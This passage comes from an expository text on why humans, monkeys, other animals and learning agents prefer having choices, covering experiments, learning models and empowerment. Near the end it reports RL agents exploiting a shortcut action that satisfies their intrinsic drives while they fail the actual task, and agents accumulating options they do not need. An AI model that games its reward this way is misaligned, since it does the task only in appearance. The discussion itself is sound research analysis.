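Bown found a preference for pairs, but in experiments published by Brenner and colleagues in 1999, people tended to avoid grouped options, even though the group offered more choice. Students chose, for instance, between a seafood restaurant and their choice of an Italian, Mexican or Thai one. Each of the four restaurants was the lone option for a different set of students. If grouping made no difference, the percentages who picked the lone restaurant in the four versions would add up to 100. Across nine such problems, which included restaurants, videos and gifts, the total averaged 116.

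Brenner and colleagues suggested that comparing the items within a group draws attention to what each one lacks. A pair with one clearly inferior item should suffer less from this, because the better item has few drawbacks by comparison. That might explain why Bown's pairs were attractive, but her casino effect was strongest when the third spinner was not worse in every respect. Another difference is that Brenner's students avoided groups even though the experiment did not require them to say which item they would take.

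Preferences for longer menus also vary between countries. Bown describes a telephone survey in which Rozin and colleagues asked adults in six countries whether they would prefer an ice cream parlor with 10 flavors or one with 50. Most people in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Britain preferred 10. The United States was the only country where most did not. Respondents gave up nothing by choosing either parlor, so the survey does not show what anyone would pay for more options, but the results make it hard to regard a taste for more options as universal.

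Some people want to avoid deciding. In work that Bown reviews, Beattie, Baron and colleagues (1994) called this decision aversion, meaning that a person would rather receive an option from someone else than choose it themselves. They attributed it to expecting to regret the choice, fearing blame if it turns out badly, and wanting to treat people equally. For example, a parent with one concert ticket and two children might be glad if the organizer named the child who could go. The outcome might be the same as if she had chosen, but she would avoid favoring one child.

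*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether people delegate decisions to avoid blame. Participants could choose a fair or an unfair division of money, or delegate the choice to someone else, and those affected could punish the people involved. Delegating shifted responsibility onto the delegate, and this was a powerful motive for doing it. Bartling also worked on the best-known measurement of what people give up to keep a decision.

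The two results are compatible because delegation has different consequences in the two experiments. A principal in the first game could not escape punishment by delegating, and she learned how a project had turned out only at the end of the session. When a bad result can bring blame, a person who values control may still hand over the decision. If control is worth $5 to her but she would pay $8 to avoid blame, an experimenter would record a choice premium of minus $3 and could easily conclude that she dislikes making decisions. We also can't tell from the negative premiums in Freundt's experiment whether those participants disliked control or wanted to avoid something that came with it.

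## Monkeys tested with yoked controls and shrinking options, 2014 onward

If a monkey working alone at a computer prefers to choose, two human motives, concern about blame and doubt about a partner's abilities, can't explain the preference. But Suzuki's macaques may have preferred free choice only because it gave them what they liked best. To rule that out, experimenters have to give a monkey the same rewards whether or not it chooses.

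In *Do monkeys choose to choose?*, Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) tested six capuchins and five rhesus macaques that could already move a cursor with a joystick. Each round had four computer games: chasing a moving circle, learning which of two pictures brought food, matching a picture to a sample immediately, and matching one after a delay. Each game had four trials worth one pellet each, so a monkey could earn up to 16 pellets per round.

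Before each round, the monkey picked one of two icons. The free-choice icon opened a menu of all four games, which the monkey could play in any order. The other icon let the computer set the order. Either way, the monkey had to play all four games and move the cursor to each game's icon to start it.

In some experiments the computer used a random order, and in others it used a yoked control, repeating the order the monkey had most recently picked for itself. With the yoked control, a monkey that likes to start with the chase game gets to do so whichever icon it picks, so a better order can't explain a preference for the free-choice icon. Free choice still has some option value if the monkey's tastes change between rounds, but Perdue and colleagues found that each monkey's preferred order stayed highly consistent.

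### What the monkeys chose

At first, the monkeys showed no preference between choosing the order of the games and getting a yoked order. Over 30 choices with each of ten pairs of icons, capuchins picked the free-choice icon 53.5% of the time and macaques picked it 51.9% of the time. Five of the monkeys then worked with a single pair for about 500 rounds and still showed no preference. Perdue and colleagues suspected that the monkeys were treating both icons as start buttons, since either one led to the same games in the same order.

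The researchers then replaced the yoked order with a random one. Thirty choices per pair were again too few for any monkey to show a clear preference, but when the researchers kept the same pair for about 480 choices, seven of the 11 monkeys favored free choice. Eight did with a second long-running pair, and all 11 did with a third. Finally, the researchers brought back the yoked order with three new pairs, each for about 480 choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the free-choice icon.

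| Monkey | Random order, third pair | Yoked order, first pair | Yoked order, second pair | Yoked order, third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han (macaque) | 99 | 46 | 55 | 64 |
| Lou (macaque) | 71 | 52 | 51 | 60 |
| Obi (macaque) | 72 | 54 | 49 | 55 |
| Chewie (macaque) | 82 | 53 | 63 | 51 |
| Luke (macaque) | 76 | 46 | 44 | 61 |
| Liam (capuchin) | 79 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Nala (capuchin) | 80 | 37 | 56 | 42 |
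| Gabe (capuchin) | 88 | 52 | not tested | not tested |
| Gambit (capuchin) | 88 | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| Logan (capuchin) | 76 | 23 | 52 | 47 |
| Nkima (capuchin) | 67 | 54 | 51 | 53 |

The monkeys' preference for choosing the order over a random order is strong, but it has an ordinary explanation. Jung and Kralik (2013) report in *Get It While It's Hot* that macaques tend to take the best item first when they set the order themselves, and a random order often puts it later. Choosing the order can also bring food sooner. Suppose the four games take 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds and give the same reward. A monkey that plays the shortest first finishes a game, on average, 100 seconds after the start of the round, compared with 125 seconds in a random order.

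Perdue and colleagues acknowledge that getting food sooner may have contributed to the preference. They doubt that it explains all of it, because with the third pair of icons the preference appeared within the first 40 choices, before the monkeys could have learned much about small differences in timing. But the monkeys had already played about a thousand rounds with the first two pairs. They could have learned then that a menu of four games leads to a better round, and would have needed only to find out which new icon opened the menu.

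The evidence from the yoked order, which is the better test, is weak. Macaques picked the free-choice icon 50%, 52% and 58% of the time with the three pairs, and capuchins picked it 45%, 53% and 48% of the time. With the last pair, all five macaques picked it more than half the time. If each macaque had been equally likely to fall above or below half, that would happen one time in 32, and this was only one of six such comparisons.

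Perdue and colleagues write that no monkey preferred the yoked icon, but they tested only whether a monkey picked free choice more than half of the time. Logan picked free choice 23% of the time with the first pair, and Nala 37%. A monkey choosing at random 480 times would rarely fall outside the range from 45.5% to 54.5%. By that standard, the monkeys favored free choice in 8 of the 31 yoked tests and the yoked order in 4. Han also avoided free choice at first when the alternative was a random order, picking it 38% of the time, but reached 99% with the third pair.

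Some of these swings may have come from monkeys liking the look of one icon or repeating their last selection out of habit. Neither would explain why all 11 monkeys came to prefer free choice to a random order, but either could produce scattered results like those in the yoked tests. Georgia State University's *Decision Making*, a page on the laboratory's research, calls the yoked result "choice for choice", and *Choice, control, and animal welfare* also treats it as a general preference. The individual figures support that interpretation only for some macaques, after long experience.

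The yoked control also left a visual difference between the conditions, because the free-choice menu showed several game icons at once while the computer-set order showed only the next one. Catania and Sagvolden had removed this difference for pigeons by lighting four keys on both sides. Perdue's team could have similarly shown all four game icons in the yoked condition and made only one selectable.

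The preference could also be a learned proxy, because before the final yoked tests the monkeys had completed hundreds of rounds in which the menu really was better than a random order. A habit carried over from those rounds should have been strongest with the first yoked pair and then faded. In the macaques, the preference was absent at first and then grew, which counts against this explanation, but a rise from 50% to 58% in five animals is weak evidence.

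The monkeys gave up no food for the menu, so the experiment did not measure a choice premium. To do that, the researchers would have had to add pellets to the yoked icon until the monkeys stopped picking the menu. *Choice-based severity scale (CSS)* reports a similar procedure for a different preference. One macaque, monkey H, could do a simple task in either a cage or a laboratory. It picked the cage in all of its first 12 sessions, although the laboratory gave a larger reward per trial. When the experimenters changed the cage reward from grape juice to water, it picked the laboratory in 75% of 18 sessions.

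### Icons that shrink and vanish

Perdue and Brown (2018) built the closest animal counterpart of the door game in *Irrational choice behavior in human and nonhuman primates*. Capuchins, macaques and people chose repeatedly between two colored icons. One icon gave either one or four pellets and the other gave two or three (people received points instead), so the icons differed in risk but not in average reward. At first, both icons stayed available while the researchers measured which one each subject preferred. In the next phase, choosing one icon made the other shrink, and an icon that a subject kept ignoring eventually disappeared. Choosing a shrunken icon restored it to full size.

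People divided their choices more evenly once the icons could vanish. So did the capuchins as a group, but individuals of both monkey species varied widely. According to *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, capuchins periodically selected the icon they liked less, which kept it from disappearing.

The monkeys probably didn't give up much for this. Both icons gave an average of 2.5 pellets per choice, so a monkey could expect about 250 pellets from 100 choices however it divided them. The door players lost a click that could have earned money every time they switched rooms, but a monkey that went back to the neglected icon got food immediately and gave up only its preferred level of risk.

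That could still be a drawback for some monkeys. Xu and Kralik (2014), in *Risky business*, found that rhesus macaques consistently preferred risky options to safe ones unless the safe option gave more on average. The preference held with larger rewards and with gambles that sometimes gave nothing. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that the taste for risk may come from the tasks, which usually offer tiny rewards many times in quick succession. Choosing between a few pellets and a few more is a task of that kind, so a macaque may not mind much which icon it takes. Both papers are about macaques, but the group shift occurred in capuchins.

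An experimenter could measure how much a monkey gave up by shifting its choices by making both icons permanent and adding pellets to the less popular one until the monkey had no preference. If that took half a pellet per choice, a monkey that went back to the icon ten times to keep it available would have given up the equivalent of five pellets. Without such a measurement, calling the behavior "irrational" is a strong claim, because the monkeys got as much food as before.

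Capuchins might also switch between icons because they like variety. *Monkeys choose variety for variety's sake* (2010) describes experiments by Ariely and colleagues in which eight capuchins could exchange a token for their favorite food or for a choice from a buffet. They tended to pick the buffet, and even ate less-preferred food from it when their favorite was there. In *An Exploration of the Status Quo Bias in Nonhuman Primates*, Englund (2023) found that variety and liking for particular tasks influenced primates' choices more than an established default did. A constant taste for variety would not explain why capuchins switched more once the icons could vanish, since they could already alternate before then. But the shrinking phase came second, and the monkeys might have grown tired of their favorites by then.

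Chance can also make a preference seem to weaken. If a monkey with no preference chooses between two icons 100 times, it will pick whichever icon it happens to choose more often about 54 times on average. If the experimenter then calls that icon the monkey's favorite, the monkey will probably pick it about 50 times in the next 100 choices, even though it still has no preference. This effect is too small to explain a large shift, but it matters when the evidence is an average over a few very different animals.

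A shrinking icon may also just attract attention. Selecting it makes it jump back to full size, which could be rewarding to an animal that likes seeing its actions have an effect. But a smaller icon is harder to hit with a cursor, which would make monkeys avoid it. To separate these effects from a wish to keep the option, an experimenter could let an icon shrink to its smallest size and then stay there, still available. A monkey drawn by the movement should still go back to it, while one that wants to keep the option has no need to. A version of the door game with free restoration tested a similar distinction in people, but no equivalent version of the monkey experiment is known.

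### When a vanishing option is worth saving

If capuchins had a strong general tendency to save disappearing options, they should do so readily when it brings them more food. Babb, Prétôt and colleagues (2024), in *Capuchin monkeys' ability to choose beneficial options is inhibited by added complexity*, offered capuchins two icons worth one pellet each. The ephemeral option disappeared if the monkey didn't take it first, while the permanent option stayed until the monkey took it. A monkey therefore got both pellets if it took the ephemeral option first, but only one if it started with the permanent option.

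Capuchins can learn to take the ephemeral option first when every trial pairs it with a permanent one. Babb and colleagues tested 17 capuchins on this version and on a more complicated one, in which half of the trials offered two ephemeral options or two permanent ones. With two ephemeral options, taking either made the other vanish, so the monkey got one pellet. With two permanent options, it always got two. The extra pairs weakened the monkeys' preference for starting with the ephemeral option, and practicing the simple version first did not help.

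The rewards may explain why. Each complicated session had 20 mixed pairs, 10 ephemeral pairs and 10 permanent pairs. A monkey that picked at random in the mixed pairs would start with an ephemeral option on 20 trials, earning two pellets on ten of them and one on the other ten. It would start with a permanent option equally often and earn the same. If it tracked only how many pellets each kind of icon had earned, it would have no reason to choose the one about to disappear first. To do better, it would have to learn that the same icon is worth more in one pair than in another.

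The cleaner wrasse, a reef fish, has a similar difficulty. In the wild it eats parasites and dead tissue off other fish, and it learns to serve visitors before residents because visitors leave if they have to wait. Babb and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which adding the same extra pairs made wrasses much less likely to take the ephemeral option first, and a few came to prefer the permanent one.

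Capuchins in this task seem to have learned whether to save an option largely from the food it brought them. These results make a strong built-in urge to save vanishing options less likely, at least when the option disappears at once and returns on a later trial. The monkeys could still have a weaker urge, or one that appears only when a shrinking icon warns them that they are losing an option.

### Choice in zoos, laboratories and farms

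Animal welfare researchers want to know whether having choices improves an animal's life, which is a broader question than whether the animal will select an icon that leads to a choice. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes polar bears that paced and repeated other abnormal movements less, and played together more, when they had access to private dens. They used the dens only 2% more of the time, so the review attributes the benefit to having the choice. But a den can have ordinary option value even if a bear seldom enters it, because the bear can retreat there when another becomes aggressive.

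Another study in the review gave marmosets extra light and heat. Their behavior improved, and it improved further when they could control the source. This comes closer to separating the effect of control from the effect of the light and heat, but a marmoset with a switch can also turn on the heat when it is cold. Adding a yoked marmoset wouldn't solve this, because it would get heat when the other animal wanted it. Perdue's method avoids this problem by copying each monkey's own choices, though it works only when a monkey wants much the same thing from one round to the next. In an earlier experiment that Perdue and colleagues describe, capuchins performed better on parts of some tasks when they chose the order than when the computer repeated a yoked order. This suggests that choosing helped the monkeys, but it doesn't show that they wanted to choose.

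Truong, Schmitt and Rault (2024), in *On your terms or mine*, expected pigs to respond better to a familiar person if they could decide when to be touched. In one session, each of 28 pigs could approach the person and be stroked as it liked. In the other, the person touched the pig on a fixed schedule and ignored its attempts to get attention. The pigs sought contact about equally in both sessions and did not wag their tails more when they had control. They grunted more during the imposed contact, an average of 34 times compared with 21, which may have been a sign of frustration or a response to the person's unfamiliar behavior. The pigs could not choose between the two kinds of session.

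Few experiments have directly tested whether animals prefer to choose. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, a review of thirty years of research, cites several experiments on animals' preference for novelty and variety, but only one, Perdue's, on their preference for choice. *Freedom and Animal Welfare* considers whether freedom might be good for animals in itself, and calls for experiments on how it affects them. *Updating the Five Provisions*, a framework for animal care, holds instead that options are genuine choices only if their consequences differ. A zookeeper can reasonably follow that rule, since choices with useful consequences are the most likely to help animals, but a yoked control removes those consequences to test whether any preference for choosing remains.

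How often an animal uses an option is a poor guide to what it would give up to have it. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* reports that American minks spent four times as long in nest boxes as in swimming baths when both were available, but worked much harder to reach the bath. Only losing access to the bath raised their cortisol, a stress hormone. The review suggests making animals work for the chance to choose, too. For example, minks could push through one door to reach a single bath or through another to reach a choice of two identical baths. An experimenter could make the second door heavier until the minks stopped using it, to measure how much extra effort they would make to have a choice.

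## How a learner can come to value choice for its own sake

If a mink pushed open a heavy door to reach two identical baths, when a lighter door led to one, the extra effort would not get it a better bath. It might have learned to like choices because they usually led to better outcomes, or it might be overestimating what a choice will bring. Its liking for choice might also have evolved. These explanations differ in when the preference should fade, and experiments with people have begun to test some of them.

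### Cues that have gone with better outcomes

A secondary reinforcer is something an animal works for because it has regularly come before a basic reward such as food. *On the origin of the reward function* describes two steps by which a cue becomes one. First, a neutral cue such as a light acquires a stored value because food follows it. Later, when deciding what to do, the animal counts that value as part of the reward for any action that turns on the light.

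Having a choice could be a cue of this kind. Suppose an animal has received an average reward of 0.75 when it had a choice and 0.50 when it had none, and an experimenter now sets the average reward to 0.50 in both cases. If the animal corrects a tenth of its error after each visit to the situation with a choice, the extra 0.25 it expects there falls by about half in seven visits and by nine-tenths in 22.

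But the animal corrects its estimate of an option's value only when it tries that option. Suppose the experimenter leaves the free option at 0.75 and raises the forced one to 0.95. An animal that always takes the free option will never discover the change, and will give up 0.20 each time. An experiment is also a small part of a subject's life. If choices still lead to better outcomes elsewhere, those outcomes will keep reinforcing the value of choice, so a preference that lasts through an hour in the laboratory may still be learned.

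Psychologists had a similar argument about curiosity. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes an influential theory that animals explore only because exploring has led to food or safety. Most psychologists came to reject this theory. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. The opportunity to explore also keeps its appeal without further rewards, while a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless a basic reward, such as food, often follows it.

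The evidence about choice is much more limited. Leotti and Delgado found that cues for an upcoming choice increased activity in brain regions that process reward. But *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* reports no overall difference between cues for choice and cues for no choice, although one reward-related region responded more to the value of choice cues in people with a stronger orientation toward autonomy.

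### Overestimates from picking the best

A learner can also overrate choice even when choice has never paid better. Suppose a free stage offers two actions and a forced stage offers one, and each action pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The learner tries each action four times and uses the average payoff as its estimate. Each estimate is correct on average, at 0.50. But the learner will take whichever free action looks better, so it values the free stage at the higher of the two estimates, which is more than 0.50 on average.

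The chance that an action has paid at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 times in four tries is 1/16, 5/16, 11/16 or 15/16. The higher of two counts is at most some number only if both counts are, so these chances have to be squared. The average of the higher count is therefore

4 − (1 + 25 + 121 + 225)/256 = 2.55

Dividing by four tries gives about 0.64, against 0.50 for the forced action, so the learner overestimates what it will earn from choosing by about 0.14. Munuera and colleagues point out that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from reward, can make this error because it values each stage by the highest estimate there.

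This learner prefers choice because of a statistical mistake, not for its own sake. The mistake shrinks with experience, to about 0.06 after 24 tries of each action and 0.03 after 100. The learner could avoid it entirely by using some of the tries to pick an action and the others to estimate that action's reward. The mistake also grows with the number of alternatives. With four free actions and four tries of each, the highest estimate averages 0.75. Suzuki's human participants did prefer more alternatives to fewer, though pigeons did not reliably do so.

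### Learning more from what one chose

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) tested for a different bias by comparing how people learn from rewards they chose and rewards they were given. Their 80 participants played a game with Japanese characters. According to Brown University (2014), participants won or lost a point with each character they took, and the chance of winning ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the character. With one set of six, people picked one of two characters at a time. With a second set, which looked different, the computer marked the character they had to take.

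Niv, Langdon and Radulescu explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (2014) that the forced trials exactly replicated the free ones. Each freely chosen character therefore had a forced counterpart with the same history, and a simple learner would value the two equally. Afterward, people saw characters in pairs and picked the one they thought more likely to win. They tended to favor a freely chosen character over its forced counterpart, but only for the three characters that won more often than they lost.

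Cockburn and colleagues had predicted this from a model of how the brain assigns credit for rewards. In the model, when one action seems clearly worth taking, a region deep in the brain inhibits the cells that supply dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, less than usual. An unexpected reward then strengthens that action more than if someone else had chosen it.

They also tested the participants for variants of a gene, DARPP-32, that affects how dopamine changes connections between brain cells. People with one variant showed the strongest bias for characters that won 80% of the time, while the other participants showed the strongest bias for those that won 60% of the time. The model could reproduce this pattern. But Niv and colleagues doubt that the genetic result identifies the mechanism, because the variants probably affect the balance between learning from good and bad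 outcomes rather than the extra boost from choosing. They suggest that people may just be more attentive when they have to earn a reward by choosing correctly than when they follow instructions.

Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020) studied the same kind of bias in about a hundred people across four experiments. ENS's *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020) reports that people gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after a free choice, but weighted the two equally after a choice the experimenters had imposed. In some trials, people also saw what the other option would have given them. After free choices they learned well from gains they had made and losses they had avoided, according to the science journalist Solis, so they favored news that they had chosen correctly. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, an abstract of the research, adds that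 it made no difference whether rewards were common or rare, or whether people chose by pressing a key or by not pressing one.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. Suppose a learner moves its estimate twice as far after a better-than-expected result as after a worse one. For an action that pays 1 with probability p, the estimate V settles around the point where the upward and downward corrections balance:

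2 × p × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × V

When p is 0.5, V is 0.67. A learner that does this only after its own choices will value an action at 0.67 if it chose the action freely and at 0.50 if the same action was imposed. This error doesn't shrink with practice, unlike the error from taking the maximum. The inflated value at first belongs to the action. The learner comes to like choice itself only when it passes that value back to whatever leads to the choice, as it would with any secondary reinforcer.

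Such a bias may be useful. In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, virtual agents with the bias performed best on the same tasks, and their results varied less. This is plausible because a learner that gives less weight to bad results from its preferred action will not abandon a good action after one unlucky result. But the advantage applies to those tasks, and such a learner should be slow to notice when a good action has turned bad.

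People tend to repeat their choices, which complicates the evidence. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that a model that leaves out this habit can make learning look unequal when it isn't, since both habit and unequal learning make people stay with an option despite contrary evidence. Cockburn's result is less vulnerable to this problem because people had taken each character and its twin equally often. Some other findings also suggest that free choice strengthens learning, but they don't show a bias toward good news. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* reports faster learning after free choices than after instructed ones. *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks* reports two experiments in which rewards had a larger effect on people's next choice of task if they had chosen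 the previous task freely, though people repeated free choices partly because they had a stable preference for one task.

### Choosing when the answer is certain

Munuera and colleagues designed their first experiment so that these explanations would make different predictions. The 58 participants first learned what each image paid in separate free and forced training trials. In the test, they decided on every trial whether to go to the free stage or the forced one. The forced image always paid off as often as the better free image. In one block of trials both free images paid off 50% of the time, in another they paid off 75% and 25% of the time, and in a third one always paid off and the other never did. (Ten participants had four blocks covering the same range.)

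People chose the free stage in 64% of trials. The preference appeared as soon as the test began in all three blocks and did not fade, though it started lower in the 50% block. It was just as strong when rewards were certain, even though choosing could then only reduce how often people were rewarded. They occasionally picked the wrong image, so they got a reward 98.9% of the time after the free stage and every time after the forced one.

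The table gives illustrative predictions of how much each explanation would make a learner overrate the free stage. The second column assumes four tries of each image, the third assumes settled estimates with double weight on good news, and the fourth and fifth use a model that Munuera and colleagues fitted to people's choices. The last column shows what people did.

| Free images pay off | Taking the maximum | Unequal learning | Bonus for choosing | Bonus and pessimism | Trials in which people took the free stage |
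|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 65% |
| 75% and 25% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 | 62% |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 66% |

Taking the maximum inflates an estimate only when chance can make either action look better. If one image always gives a reward of 1 and the other never gives any, the higher estimate is 1, the same as for the forced image. Unequal learning can't push an estimate above 1 either, because 1 is the largest reward an image gives, so it could produce a preference only while the estimate for the forced image was still rising toward 1. The preference also can't come from people persuading themselves that they picked the better of two close options, as they are known to do after hard choices, because a sure reward is clearly better than none.

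The model that fitted best for most people adds a fixed bonus to whatever they receive after choosing freely. It also allows for pessimism:

value of the free stage = β × best image + (1 − β) × worst image + bonus

Here β (beta) is the weight on the better image and is unrelated to the β that measures present bias. If β is 1, the person considers only the better image, as in Q-learning. The table uses a bonus of 0.1 throughout and a β of 0.8 for the pessimist. The pessimist likes choosing when the images are equally good but avoids it when one is worthless, as if afraid of picking the wrong one.

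Adding a bonus improved the model for 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free stage overall. Adding pessimism improved it for 16 of the 58 participants, and for 14 of those 16 the model also needed a bonus. As the gap between the free images widened, the pessimists' preference for choosing fell and other people's rose, so the group average stayed at about 64%.

The average premium of 17% came from Munuera and colleagues' second experiment. The forced image's chance of a reward rose from 75% to 85% and then 95%, while the better free image stayed at 75%. People took the free stage in 68%, 49% and 39% of trials, respectively. Even in the last block, 32 of the 36 people sometimes chose for themselves. Each time, this lowered their chance of a reward by at least 20 percentage points, and in total the group lost about 8% of what it could have earned in that block.

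When Munuera and colleagues asked their participants to estimate how often each image led to a reward, the estimates were fairly accurate and no higher for the free images than for the forced ones. Cockburn's participants, however, had judged freely chosen characters more likely to win than the matching forced ones. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. A small bias could decide a choice between two characters but be too small to notice in estimates on a scale from 0 to 100. Still, the estimates suggest that Munuera's participants knew roughly how much reward they were giving up.

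However, participants weren't giving up much money, because everyone received €40. They had been told that €10 of it depended on performing every trial correctly, but the euro signs they earned on the screen didn't add to their payment. The 17% is therefore a share of the chance of seeing a euro sign. Munuera and colleagues expect that paying enough for each success would eventually eliminate the preference in most people.

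In the third experiment, the same 36 people did not always get the image they selected. Every image gave a reward 75% of the time. In some blocks, the computer replaced the selected image with the other one in 15% or 30% of trials, whether the person or the computer had selected it. The computer also varied its own selections at random, so the forced stage offered at least as much variety as the free one.

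With no swaps, people chose the free stage in 69% of trials, so a wish for variety does not explain the preference. Swaps reduced this by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, which could have been chance. But as swaps became more common, people became less likely to switch to the free stage after a forced trial, though they returned to it after a free one as often as before.

People also responded differently to rewards when the computer swapped the image they had picked. Without a swap, they were more likely to pick the same image again if it had been rewarded. After a swap, they mostly repeated their original choice whether or not they had received a reward. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. It could also be a sensible response to a result that seemed to carry little information about the image they had wanted. The test of control was mild, because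 at least 70% of selections still went through. The preference for choosing did weaken in the 2024 experiments that varied how far people's actions determined the outcomes.

These experiments make it hard to explain the whole preference by curiosity or inflated estimates. They fit an intrinsic value of choice, but a bonus in a model only measures how much people overvalue what they chose. Choice could instead be a secondary reinforcer, learned over a lifetime, that a few dozen trials are too few to weaken. Munuera and colleagues also note that bonuses and unequal learning rates often predict similar behavior. They suggest that choice may have acquired its value because it was useful in the environments where our learning system evolved.

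### Rewards shaped by selection

Computer simulations show how selection can turn a means into an end. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies what counts as reward. Designers usually reward the result they want. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead tried thousands of reward functions and kept the one whose agents did best by a separate measure, which they called fitness. The agents learned only from reward, not from fitness, much as an animal feels hunger but not its reproductive success.

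In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. Every function that did better than rewarding food alone penalized thirst. But the penalty had to be about the right size, since some functions made drinking so rewarding that the agents ate too rarely.

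A second experiment used two boxes. To eat, an agent had to open a closed box and take the food in the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded agents for opening boxes as well as for eating, so they learned to find and open the boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared, these agents could eat right away, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes mattered. The successful agents also ran back and forth to use both boxes, which got them more food than waiting at one.

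Opening a box is rewarding in itself for the agent, although selection favored that reward only because opening boxes leads to food. Singh and colleagues count it as a primary reward, like the taste of food, rather than a secondary reinforcer. A secondary reinforcer depends on a prediction that food will follow, which experience can correct. The built-in reward doesn't depend on a prediction, so the agents would still have had a reason to open the boxes even if they had stayed empty for all 20,000 steps.

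Such rewards help most when an agent cannot work out for itself what is useful. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) built an agent that hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors and could plan a limited number of steps ahead. They added a reward for actions it had not taken recently. The reward did not help an agent that could not plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, the most the task ever required. It helped agents between those extremes a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning did.

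In another version, the agent could plan far ahead but could see a worm only by standing on it. When it was rewarded only for eating, it caught almost nothing and did worse than an agent moving at random. With the extra reward, it ate 65% as much as an ideal agent that kept track of where it had looked. The same reasoning fits Navarro and colleagues' suggestion that people keep spare options because they plan badly. An animal that cannot foresee which options it will need might do better if it likes having them for their own sake. It would not need that liking if it could calculate what the options were worth.

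None of these searches included a reward for the number of options an agent had, so they show only that selection could produce a taste for choice. They also suggest that the best taste would depend on the circumstances. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes work by Del Verme and colleagues, who used simulated evolution to search for the skills an agent should acquire before facing unknown tasks. The best skills depended on how much time the agent would have and on the physical rules of its world, so a set that suited one setting could work badly in another.

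*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a reward function found by search, both on a new task and against a new temptation. The agents had to fetch objects and open doors in simulated rooms. In addition to finishing the task, the function rewarded them for new views and for the first pickup, the first drop and the first change to a door or box in each attempt. On a task not used in the search, agents with these extra rewards averaged a success rate of 0.46 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents rewarded only for finishing. Agents with a reward designed by hand to favor the events that mattered in that task averaged 0.77.

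Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an extra action that satisfied all four drives at once. Their average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that agents without any drives achieved on that task. Taking this action once at the start of an attempt gave agents all the extra reward available from the drives at that point, leaving none for picking things up or opening doors. The agents collected an average of 0.637 out of a possible 0.640 in extra reward but usually failed the task.

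The search could not have removed this weakness, because the shortcut did not exist during the search. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the environments used for selection. Evolution could not plan ahead in this way, and an animal's ancestors would rarely have encountered two food sources that were identical and equally certain to last. Selection would therefore have had little opportunity to remove a preference for a second key that adds nothing.

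## Artificial agents that gather more means than they need

An engineer can make an artificial agent prefer having options by rewarding it for having them, though it is unclear whether evolution gave pigeons a similar preference for a second key. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also keep options open without being rewarded for it. The route to whatever the agent is rewarded for may pass through situations with many options, or the agent may keep collecting something that was useful in training but no longer is. Telling these cases apart requires observing what the agent does when another option adds nothing.

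### A reward for being able to do many things

In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as the influence an agent has on its environment, so far as the agent can perceive that influence. An agent has high empowerment where its different actions reliably lead to states that it can tell apart. In symbols,

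empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what its sensors register a set number of steps later, and p(a) is the probability of each action. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, which is the number of bits that S reveals about A. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity. It is the most information that a sender could get through a noisy line, and here the agent sends by acting and receives through its sensors.

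*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the simplest cases. An agent whose actions do nothing has 0 bits of empowerment, and one that can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will has log₂ N bits, so eight states give 3 bits. Noise lowers empowerment. If an agent has one button for each of two rooms but ends up in the wrong room 11% of the time, its empowerment is about half a bit. If it ends up in the wrong room half the time, its empowerment is zero, even though it still visits both rooms.

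The formula does not depend on what the states are worth. Suppose an agent's reward is the food it gets plus 0.1 for each bit of empowerment, and it can take a corridor to one feeding place or a corridor to two identical ones. If it can tell the two places apart, the second adds one bit, so the agent would give up almost 0.1 units of food for a feeding place that brings it no more food. A third place would add another 0.058 to the reward, and a fourth 0.042. The designers may have built in this choice premium for a practical reason, just as selection favored box-opening in Singh's simulated agents because it led to food, but the agent itself values options intrinsically.

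The reward for having many options, called empowerment, does not wear off with experience. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares it with built-in rewards for novelty and information. Unlike those two, empowerment does not depend on how uncertain the agent is or how often it has visited a place. The agent only has to be where it could do many things, whether or not it does them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent with a similar reward could stay in a fairly small area with many reachable states and keep switching among them.

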